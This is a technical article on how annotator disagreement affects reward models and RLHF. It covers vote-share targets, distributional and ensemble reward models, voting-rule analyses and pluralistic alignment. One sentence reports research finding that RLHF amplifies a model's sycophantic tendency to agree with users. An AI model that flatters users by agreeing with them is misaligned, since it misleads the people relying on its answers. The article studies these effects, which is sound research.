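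When each photograph had 5 to 50 votes, training on single drawn votes did slightly better than training on the vote share in every setting. Each setting had only five runs, too few for any one difference to be convincing after correcting for the number of tests.

Drawing a new vote on each pass gave a log-loss of 0.503. The log-loss rose to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when the classifier saw the same drawn label for 5, 10 and 50 passes in a row, probably because it had time to memorise the label. A developer who has bought one label per comparison can't draw another, so single labels are at a disadvantage in long training runs. These classifiers made 200 passes through the data, but reward models usually make only a few, which leaves less time for memorising. With so few passes, drawing one vote per pass would also leave some votes unused if a developer has five per comparison, so the vote share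 is the better choice.

Photographs also differ from AI responses in that many blurry pictures of cats look alike, so a classifier can learn what makes people hesitate. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that it is harder to learn from a few thousand varied comparisons why people disagreed about one particular answer.

### Five ways of combining ratings

The largest reported benefit from keeping disagreement comes from a training experiment in Ali and colleagues' survey of gender-related prompts. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

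| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged and rounded | −0.229 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 against 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between annotators contains useful information, which majority voting suppresses.

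The amount of training data could explain part of the result. There were 5,475 ratings of 1,761 responses, so keeping every rating provided up to three times as much data as a majority vote. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, which leaves only about 250 unanimous ones. The language models started without safety filters, and more training of any kind would tend to move them further from that starting point. A fairer test would give every version the same number of training steps.

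The five-point scale may explain why averaging did so well. Data size doesn't, because averaging also produces one rating per response. When three people rate a response 1, 2 and 5, there is no most common rating, so the majority rule picks one at random, while the average uses all three. With about three raters per response, majority voting on this scale is often close to choosing one person's rating, and those two methods had similar results. Three people choosing between A and B always produce a majority, so the 53% figure is weak evidence about ordinary preference comparisons.

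Lower toxicity is also a different goal from matching what people think, since a model could score better in this experiment by becoming less toxic than most raters would ask for. The result is stronger evidence for keeping the full range of a rating scale than for keeping minority opinions.

### Choosing a target for each kind of disagreement

In none of these experiments did researchers train reward models on human comparisons with equal amounts of data for each method, run each method several times and test the results against human vote shares. Until they do, they have to choose the training target mainly by the arithmetic and the cause of the disagreement.

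| Kind of disagreement | Training target |
|---|---|
| Mistakes, where one response is correct | The checked answer, or else the estimated chance that each response is correct |
| Missing context or unclear instructions | New labels, after fixing the problem |
| One person answering differently on different occasions | Vote share, or single labels |
| Taste | Vote share, or single labels |
| Differing values | Individual labels with annotator codes, and a vote share only as a summary |

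If the developer can't estimate how accurate the annotators are, a majority label is a reasonable substitute in the first row. In the other rows, it's a poor default because it would exaggerate a preference that the developer is trying to measure. When the cause of the disagreement is unknown, the vote share is safer because it still favours the correct response as long as most annotators choose it.

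One reward model can learn from several kinds of target because they are all numbers between 0 and 1. An arithmetic problem with a checked answer can have a target of 1, and a poem with a 3-to-2 vote can have a target of 0.6. An "about equal" answer counts as half a vote for each side, so two votes for A, one for B and two ties also give 0.6, compared with 0.67 if the ties are left out. Single labels can go into the same dataset as vote shares, but mixing single labels with majority labels on similar prompts would make the model's confidence depend on how many people judged each comparison.

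When annotators disagree because their values differ, even an accurate vote share omits how strongly they hold their views. If 60% of people want an AI to help with a request and 40% firmly want it to refuse, the target is 0.6, the same as for a poem that 60% slightly prefer to another. The developer may want to handle the two cases very differently, and can do so only by keeping the individual labels alongside the target.

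## Reward models that predict disagreement

A standard reward model gives each response one score, so it can predict disagreement only by giving two responses similar scores. Equal scores might mean that annotators see no difference between two limericks, or that half of them firmly want the AI to help with the video game about overthrowing the government and half firmly want it to refuse. The developer can safely use either limerick, but has to decide whether the AI should help with the game.

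One score per response also rules out some patterns of votes. For example, annotators might split evenly between a plain answer and a provocative answer to the same question. Against a weak answer, the plain one might get 92% of the votes and the provocative one only 74%, because some annotators strongly dislike the provocative answer. A Bradley-Terry model has to give the plain and provocative answers equal scores to match the even split, so it must predict the same result for both against the weak answer. A distributional reward model can fit all three results because it predicts a spread of judgments instead of one score.

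### Rewards with a mean and a spread

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe each response's reward with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For response A, the model outputs a mean, r(A), and a standard deviation, sd(A). To predict a vote, imagine drawing one reward for each response, independently, and choosing the response with the higher draw:

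P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(sd(A)² + sd(B)²))

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If the plain and provocative answers both have a mean of 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 3 respectively, and the weak answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives the three results above. The plain answer beats the weak one with probability Φ(2/√2), or 92%, and the provocative answer beats it with probability Φ(2/√10), or 74%. Training minimises the log-loss, as it does for a Bradley-Terry model.

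Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect "hidden context", their term for anything that affects the votes but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotator was. They tested for it on HH-RLHF, where annotators judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Their measure, r², is the variance of the mean rewards divided by the sum of that variance and the average squared standard deviation. Like alpha, it is the share of variation that comes from differences between items. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when they trained on both together without telling the model which criterion applied. The model's predictions therefore reflected the conflict in the combined data, though mixing two opposed sets of instructions is an unusually strong form of hidden context.

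The same loss did poorly when Zhang and colleagues tried it on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The model matched annotators' preferences only 53% and 57% of the time, against 66% and 68% for Bradley-Terry models. One weakness is that the loss uses only which response won and ignores ties and strength of preference.

Zhang and colleagues' own version uses all five possible answers. It treats a reward difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. The area under the bell curve in each range is the predicted share of that answer. These are the predictions for three pairs of responses with independent rewards:

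| Means | Standard deviation of each reward | A significantly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.3 | 0% | 12% | 76% | 12% | 0% |
| Equal | 1.5 | 24% | 17% | 19% | 17% | 24% |
| A higher by 2 | 0.3 | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first row could be the limericks and the second the video game. A Bradley-Terry model would give both a gap of zero.

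The training loss is the KL divergence between the annotators' answers and the predicted ones:

loss = Σ observed share × ln(observed share / predicted share)

Suppose two annotators think A is significantly better and two think B is. Under Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss, the first two rows of the table do equally well, at ln 2, or 0.69, per vote, so this comparison alone gives the model no reason to predict a wide spread. Under Zhang and colleagues' loss, the narrow spread costs 2.5 and the wide one 0.77. (These figures include a small adjustment that they make to keep any predicted share from being zero.)

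They also drop the assumption that the two rewards are independent. Someone who likes one response will usually like a very similar one too, so the difference between the two rewards varies less from person to person than the rewards themselves would suggest:

variance of the difference = sd(A)² + sd(B)² − 2ρ × sd(A) × sd(B)

Here ρ is the correlation between the rewards. Zhang and colleagues set it to the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1 that they tuned. With both standard deviations at 1.5, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the standard deviation of the difference from 2.1 to 1.5. Because ρ comes from the votes, it isn't available for a new comparison, and they use it only in training. To find disputed comparisons afterwards, they calculate

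|r(A) − r(B)| − λ × (sd(A) + sd(B))

where λ is another tuned constant. A low value, from similar means and wide spreads, suggests a dispute.

### Predicting the whole rating scale

A normal distribution has one peak, so it poorly describes ratings that split into two groups. If half of the annotators rate a response 1 and the other half rate it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A normal distribution with those values puts 55% of its probability between 1.5 and 4.5, although no annotator gave a rating in that range.

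Zhang and colleagues' second design avoids this by treating the five ratings as separate categories. For each response, a classifier predicts the share of annotators who would give it each score from 1 to 5. It is trained with the same kind of KL loss. The response with the higher average predicted score is preferred. To detect disagreement, they multiply the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. The product is 0.25 if half of annotators rate a response 1 and half rate it 5, and zero if everyone rates it 3. It is also zero if half rate it 2 and half rate it 4, so it misses milder disagreement. The classifier needs separate ratings of each response, as in HelpSteer2, rather than just a choice between two responses.

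In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) also remove the fixed categories. A small network turns random noise into a possible reward, and running it 32 times gives a distribution of rewards that can have any shape. They compared these distributions with individual HelpSteer2 ratings on a 0-to-4 scale, using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far ratings would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80, against 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the same mix of ratings for every response. For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse on two others.

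The diffusion model predicted separate peaks for 63% of the responses that received both low and high helpfulness ratings. But it also predicted them for 38% of the responses whose ratings were at most one point apart, so two peaks are weak evidence that people disagree about a particular response.

### An ensemble that votes like the annotators

Another approach is to train several ordinary reward models that disagree with one another as often as people do. In Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, each model in such an ensemble has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Each model votes for the response it scores higher, however small the gap. The ensemble's predicted share for A is the total weight of the models that vote for A. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

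average of (predicted share − true share)² ≤ ε

over comparisons drawn from the prompts and responses of interest. With an ε of 0.01, the predicted shares are typically within about 10 percentage points of the true ones.

A small ensemble can achieve this however large the population is. Halpern and colleagues assume that each person's preferences follow some reward function, so an ensemble can be built by giving equal weight to the reward functions of k people picked at random. If a share p of the population prefers A, the ensemble's share is the average of k random votes, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Since the average error over all possible draws is at most 1/(4k), at least one draw must have an error no larger than that. So 1/(4ε) models, rounded up, are enough, which means 25 models for an ε of 0.01 or eight for an ε of about 0.03.

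The proof shows that a good ensemble exists but doesn't give a way to find one, because nobody can observe people's full reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares. Another theorem limits how much weight a calibrated ensemble can give to outliers, but it rules out little when annotators often disagree. In MultiPref, the majority's share averages 63%, so even the best single reward model contradicts at least 37% of individual judgments. A model would have to contradict more than 74% of them to count as an outlier under the theorem.

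In practice, the models train one at a time. The first learns to match the vote shares. Each later model trains on the residual, which is the observed share minus the current ensemble's predicted share, and the procedure then readjusts all the weights. If the data list the two responses in random order, training on the residual is equivalent to giving the new model a target of 0.5 plus the residual. Suppose people split 60 to 40 in favour of A, and the first model votes for A. The ensemble predicts 1, so the residual is −0.4 and the next model's target is 0.1, which pushes it strongly towards B. If it votes for B, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would match the votes exactly. On a unanimous comparison that the first model got right, the residual is zero and the target is 0.5, so the comparison doesn't push the next model towards either response.

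Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, on four datasets. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models often had a lower calibration error than any single model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six models.

That comparison is easier to win than it sounds, because it requires the single model to vote for one response outright. If the majority's share is p, the best possible squared error for such a vote is (1 − p)². Always predicting an even split gives an error of (p − 0.5)², and the first error exceeds the second by exactly 0.75 − p. Whenever the majority's share averages less than 75%, a rule that predicts 50% for everything beats every single model in this comparison:

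| Dataset | Comparisons | Average votes per comparison | Average majority share | Error from always predicting 50%, relative to the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (from reward models, not people) | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.09 higher |

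A harder test would be a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares and judged by its predicted probabilities.

The ensemble's members rank responses differently, but the differences may have little to do with values. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models' top-ranked responses were all cautious and neutral, and differed mainly in emphasis and length. This fits the finding that many disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 are about style.

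### Models of particular annotators or groups

A model can also predict each annotator's votes separately. *Beyond Consensus* describes a family of models that learn an embedding, a list of numbers, for each annotator and combine it with a representation of the text. Training sums the loss over all annotators' labels. The model can then predict how a known annotator would judge a new item, but it has no embedding for someone who supplied no labels. Averaging the predictions across annotators gives a vote share.

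*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that large preference datasets are often anonymous or contain too few comparisons per person for this. The average annotator labelled about 225 comparisons in MultiPref and 75 in HelpSteer2, and would label 50 under the 10,000-label plan described earlier. Fifty labels are enough to estimate, to within about 14 percentage points, how often someone picks the longer response, but not to learn that person's tastes in poetry, medical advice and refusals separately.

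Group models fit one reward function to each group of people, which gives each function more data than fitting one per person. The developer can define the groups by survey answers or by clustering people who vote alike. Halpern and colleagues point out that very narrow groups leave too little data for each model. Broad groups still contain much of the disagreement.

| Type of model | Labels needed for training | Annotator information needed |
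|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | Strength of preference, including ties | None |
| Five-point classifier | A separate rating of each response | None |
| Pairwise-calibrated ensemble | Vote shares | None |
| Group | Any kind, with enough for each group | Group membership, or codes for clustering |
| Annotator-specific | Any kind, with many from each person | A code for each annotator |

A simpler alternative is a judge that reads both responses and predicts the vote share directly, like the one Li and colleagues trained. It can fit any pattern of votes, including the pattern for the plain, provocative and weak answers, but it doesn't produce a score for a single response.

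### Preference accuracy and its ceiling

Preference accuracy is how often a model's preferred response matches an annotator's choice. No model can reach 100% when annotators disagree. If 60% of people prefer A, always predicting A is right 60% of the time, and nothing does better without knowing who is voting. With mu as the average label on a comparison, coded +1 for A and −1 for B, the best possible accuracy is

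accuracy ceiling = (1 + mean of |mu|) / 2

Alpha puts bounds on this ceiling. When the names A and B are assigned at random and there are no ties, alpha is the mean of mu². The mean of |mu| lies between alpha and its square root, so the ceiling lies between (1 + alpha)/2 and (1 + √alpha)/2. For an alpha of 0.25, the range is 62.5% to 75%. The ceiling is at the lower bound if people agree completely on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, and at the upper bound if every comparison has the same split.

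MultiPref's weighted kappa of 0.268 is not quite the same statistic as alpha. If alpha were similar, the ceiling on accuracy would be between 63% and 76%, so an accuracy of 66% could be close to the best possible. A new model that scores no higher than an old one may still be better at predicting how many people agree, so accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between them.

### Detecting disputed comparisons

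Zhang and colleagues tested whether their models could identify comparisons where annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
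| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Five-point classifier | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model raised detection on MultiPref from 0.458 to 0.615 without losing accuracy. The classifier raised detection on HelpSteer2 from 0.482 to 0.648 but lost a little accuracy.

These scores are far too low for a developer to rely on the flags. About 11% of MultiPref comparisons are disputed in this sense. Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons, 110 of them disputed, and sends the 200 with the highest dispute scores to extra annotators. If the model's dispute scores follow bell curves of equal width for disputed and undisputed comparisons, an AUROC of 0.615 means those 200 would include about 35 disputed comparisons, against 22 in a random selection. On HelpSteer2, where 15% are disputed and the AUROC is 0.648, the 200 selected would include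 about 52 of the 150 disputed comparisons, against 30 at random.

The estimates are also imprecise. A test set of 500 MultiPref comparisons would contain about 55 disputed ones, so the AUROC would have a standard error of roughly 0.04. The difference between the classifier and the mean-and-variance model on HelpSteer2 could be due to chance.

Part of the improvement over single-score models may come from a better rule for identifying disputes from the scores. For single-score models, Zhang and colleagues treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of dispute. With that rule, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a much larger single-score model, got 0.400 on MultiPref. Flagging large gaps instead would have given 0.600, close to the mean-and-variance model's 0.615. This is likely because many small gaps belong to comparisons that annotators call ties, while annotators take strong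 opposite sides mainly when the responses differ a lot. The mean-and-variance model's λ was tuned on 500 other comparisons, so a fair baseline would also use those comparisons to choose whether to flag small or large gaps.

Disagreement is also hard to predict for other kinds of text. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) finds only a moderate correlation between predicted and actual variance in ratings. Items that drew opposing views were harder to predict, and models often underestimated how divided the raters were.

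### Calibration error with few votes

Calibration error measures how far the predicted shares are from the actual ones. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) argues for measuring it alongside the correlation between predicted and human uncertainty. A model that always predicts half the true variance has a perfect correlation but badly understates disagreement. Predicting the average share for every comparison may give a fairly low calibration error, but it doesn't distinguish divided comparisons from unanimous ones.

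Small panels inflate calibration error. Suppose a share p of people prefer A, the model predicts q, and n people vote. If s is their vote share, the average squared error is

average of (q − s)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n

The last term comes from chance in which people voted, and no model can remove it. For a comparison that splits people 60 to 40, with four votes, the term is 0.24/4, or 0.06. A model that correctly predicts 60% therefore has an expected error of 0.06, and one that predicts 50% has an expected error of 0.07. With a single vote, the expected errors are 0.24 and 0.25.

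The extra term is the same for every model tested on the same votes, so it doesn't change which model is best on average. But it makes errors from different datasets hard to compare, since a dataset with eight votes per comparison has a smaller term than an equally divisive one with four. It also makes relative improvements look smaller. In the four-vote example, changing the prediction from 50% to 60% eliminates all the avoidable error but lowers the measured error by only a seventh.

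A developer with at least two votes per comparison can estimate the sampling variance of the vote share and subtract it. For a comparison with n votes and an observed share s, the estimate s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is correct on average. A 3-to-2 vote gives 0.24/4, or 0.06. The developer averages these estimates over the 500 comparisons with five labels each in the 10,000-label plan, then subtracts that average from the model's average squared error. The remainder estimates the average squared difference between the predictions and the population's real shares.

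### What the votes leave undetermined

Even a model with no calibration error can give a wrong description of the people who voted. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise votes do not determine the scale of a mean-and-variance model. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted vote shares unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. A standard deviation of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, though ratios such as r² are unaffected. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs fix the scale, because doubling the rewards would turn some predicted slight preferences into significant ones.

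Fang and colleagues fix it with two quality thresholds for single responses. If the thresholds are −1 and 1 on the reward scale, and 84% of people would place a response above the lower one and 16% above the higher one, its mean reward is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 4.

In their experiments, however, the threshold labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, so the learned spread may not reflect disagreement among people. Among models trained on MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model with added labels from one AI judge reached 80.4% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model. On PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, it reached 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for Bradley-Terry. Without the added labels, it performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. The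 RewardBench gain may partly come from information about answer quality in the AI judge's labels.

Pairwise shares also can't reveal which preferences go together. Suppose response A refuses a request, B gives partial help with a warning, and C helps fully. Two very different populations produce the same pairwise votes:

| Population | A against B | B against C | A against C | Favourite of the three |
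|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | A 50%, C 50% |
| All six possible rankings are equally common | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | One third each |

In the first population, B is everyone's second choice, which matters to a developer looking for a compromise. A perfectly calibrated ensemble could match either population. Halpern and colleagues accept this ambiguity and aim for any ensemble that fits the shares, so the ensemble's members shouldn't be mistaken for real groups of people.

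Asking annotators to choose the best of three responses would distinguish these two populations. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for rewards that are normally distributed and may be correlated. Infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit the same pairwise shares, but best-of-three choices determine the means and correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale. The proof assumes normal distributions, so it doesn't guarantee that three-way choices would identify every mixture of camps. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result, that identifying hidden types of annotators requires rankings of three or more responses.

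These results apply when the developer has only the pairwise shares. Annotator codes can also help tell the two populations apart if the same person judges A against B and B against C. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but only a third of them do in the second. A developer who already collects codes can add such linked comparisons for a few prompts without changing the form.

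These models cannot distinguish firm disagreement from wavering if each annotator in the training data judged each item only once, for the reason Saravanan and colleagues give. A developer can check the predictions against repeated judgments by the same annotators. If the predicted disagreement mostly reflects stable differences between people, it should be higher for the types of prompt where tau is high, not only for those where annotators often contradict themselves.

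## What to optimise when people disagree

Even if a developer keeps every label and trains a reward model that correctly predicts a 60–40 split, the resulting AI system can still give the majority's preferred response almost every time. This happens because the last step of RLHF uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to score highly on the reward model.

### How 60–40 becomes 58 to 1

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the probability under the new policy, and r(y) the reward model's score. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

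Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new policy from the starting model, and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β × ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β × ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

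β × ln Z − β × Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π\*(y))

The policy affects only the second term, which is a KL divergence and so is never negative. It is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy. For two responses,

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the reward model has learned that a share p of people prefer A, exp(r(A) − r(B)) equals p/(1 − p). Optimisation therefore multiplies the starting odds by p/(1 − p) raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the same rule and report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. These are the results when 60% of people prefer A and the starting model gives A and B equally often:

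| Training labels | Odds of A to B with β = 1 | Odds of A to B with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 1.5 to 1 (A 60% of the time) | 58 to 1 (98.3%) |
| Majority of three | 1.84 to 1 (64.8%) | 447 to 1 (99.8%) |

With β at 0.1, users will rarely see the minority's preferred response whether the reward model is trained on vote shares or majority labels. Training on vote shares makes the odds in favour of the majority's preferred response about eight times less lopsided, but for an 80–20 split they are still about a million to one.

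The penalty does protect responses that the starting model strongly favours. If that model gives B 100 times as often as A, odds of 58 to 1 in favour of A still leave B ahead. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same effect for a model's tendency to agree with users, and finds that optimisation changes little when the starting model almost always behaves one way.

Some developers skip reinforcement learning and use best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The size of the gap between scores doesn't affect the choice. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and A scores even slightly higher, the system keeps B only when all N responses are B. With eight responses, that happens 0.4% of the time, whether 51% or 99% of people prefer A.

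Setting β to 1 would reproduce the 60–40 split, but the same β applies to every prompt. Suppose the starting model gets a sum right half the time, and 90% of annotators choose the correct answer. The trained model would then give the wrong answer 10% of the time with β at 1, but only about once in 3.5 billion attempts with β at 0.1.

Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety (with weight α) and one that keeps responses plausible under the starting model (with weight β). This raises the starting model's odds to the power β/α and the vote odds to the power 1/α, so an α of 1 gives vote shares proportional influence. However, the starting model's influence can become very weak. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, a garbled response that was a million times less likely than a fluent one becomes only four times less likely, unless the reward model also gives it a lower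 score. Their experiments worked best with settings between the standard one and full proportionality. They suggest that noisy labels may be one reason, because favouring the majority corrects random errors.

The right strength of optimisation therefore depends on why people disagree, and a single setting for all prompts can't take that into account.

### What a single reward adds up

When there are more than two responses, a reward model has to combine annotators' conflicting preferences into one ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model does this by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

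The proof is short if the developer compares every pair equally often and the model can give each response any score. At the lowest loss, raising or lowering r(y) slightly brings no improvement, which requires that

average of P(y preferred to z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here σ is the logistic function, and both averages run over the other responses z. The left side is the Borda score of y. If we also count y's comparison with itself as a half on both sides, the averages run over the same set for every response. The right side is then the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

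This can differ from average welfare. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. The developer has to decide how much it should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The numbers here are invented and show how much each group benefits from each response. Students vote for whichever benefits them more.

| Response | Well-off students (60%) | Middle-income (30%) | Low-income (10%) | Borda score | Average benefit |
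|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the grant | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.1 |
| One-line mention | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.65 | 2.3 |
| Full guide to applying | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.2 |

A model trained on majority labels ranks "no mention" first because it beats each of the other responses by 60 to 40. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this method as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A model trained on every label ranks the one-line mention first. Neither model ranks the full guide first, although it has the highest average benefit.

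A better method of fitting the model would not fix this. If the guide were worth 3 to low-income students instead of 20, every vote would be the same, but the guide would have the lowest average benefit of the three responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons alone are not enough to identify the response with the highest average benefit. They also identify conditions under which the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit, mainly that people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because one response matters a great deal to a few people.

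Ignoring how strongly people feel has some advantages. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Borda count also tends to favour compromises, such as the one-line mention, over responses that divide people. Critics reply that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones, a complaint many users of AI systems would recognise.

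Borda count has two further weaknesses. First, people can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the well-off students claimed to prefer the full guide to the one-line mention, the Borda score of the one-line mention would fall to 0.35 and "no mention" would win. Second, the result depends on which responses the developer includes. Adding two paraphrases of the one-line mention lowers its score to 0.575, because it splits the vote evenly with its copies, and "no mention" wins again. Language models often produce paraphrases, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern, Micha and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

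### How much welfare can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far these methods can fall short. They assume that each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1, and that each person votes by a Bradley-Terry rule of their own:

P(person prefers A to B) = σ(s × (benefit of A − benefit of B))

The sharpness s sets how reliably people vote for what benefits them. At a sharpness of 5, someone who gets a benefit of 1 from A and 0 from B votes for A 99.3% of the time. A method's distortion is the highest possible average benefit divided by the average benefit the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

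Votes lose information about the size of a benefit because the logistic curve flattens. At a sharpness of 5, a benefit gap of 1 moves a person's probability of voting for the better response 49 percentage points above an even split, while a gap of 0.1 moves it 12 points. Ten times the benefit therefore has only about four times the effect on the vote. Suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from A and nothing from B, and the other 80% get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The vote is almost exactly even, but the average benefit is 0.20 for A and 0.08 for B. If there are many responses like B and only one like A, every comparison looks like a tie and no method can find A except by luck.

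Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

This is 1.08 at a sharpness of 1 and 2.53 at a sharpness of 5. Without a drift penalty, RLHF's worst case at a sharpness of 5 is above 2.53 but no higher than 6.4. When the policy has to stay close to a starting model, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with the sharpness, for example when annotators mostly compare responses that the starting model rarely gives, so the reward model is least accurate on the responses the starting model usually gives.

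Nash learning from human feedback does achieve the best possible bound, with or without a limit on drift. It looks for a policy that no rival policy would beat in a vote, without relying on a single score. But the bound only covers the worst case, so Nash learning isn't always the best choice. For the college assistant, it would choose "no mention", the response with the lowest average benefit. It doesn't protect minorities either. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when slightly more than half of people prefer one of two responses, both Nash learning and RLHF without a penalty choose that response every time.

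These bounds show that better optimisation can't make up for information that annotators never gave. They come from populations constructed as worst cases, so they don't measure how much welfare real systems lose.

### Alternatives and the labels they need

This table lists several options for a developer who doesn't want to pick one winning response for everyone. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) call the first three "Overton", "steerable" and "distributional" pluralism.

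| What the system does | What the developer needs to collect |
|---|---|
| Gives several reasonable answers in one response | Which answers people find acceptable, not only which they like best |
| Adapts to the user | Annotator codes or group membership, and the same kind of information about users |
| Gives each answer as often as a population would | The share of a defined population that gives each answer |
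| Protects the worst-off group | Group membership and strength of preference |
| Asks for clarification | Judgments made with the missing context, and comparisons that include a clarifying question |
| Follows a written rule | Judgments of whether responses comply with the rule |

An ensemble of reward models can support any of the first three. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest showing responses from every member, picking the member that suits the user, or picking one at random according to the members' weights.

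Adapting to the user can bring large gains. If the college assistant gave each group its favourite response, the average benefit would be 4.7, compared with 3.2 for the best single response. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how to do this when one person can belong to several groups. Their method needs one comparison per person, plus each person's group membership during both training and use. They tested it on comparisons simulated from human ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which means that group got roughly 93% of the benefit of its own best single coffee instead of 78%. Coffee is an easy case because people don't mind if strangers drink something different.

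Pairwise votes aren't enough to match a population's answers, because populations with different favourites can produce identical votes. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, instead trained a small language model on the full spread of answers to US opinion polls. On questions it hadn't seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's was 0.13, against 0.22 for the original model. But the training could have odd side effects, and a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative ability. When only votes are available, Kim and colleagues calculate which population shares are consistent with them and choose a policy close to those shares. This guarantees minorities some weight, though not exactly in proportion to their numbers.

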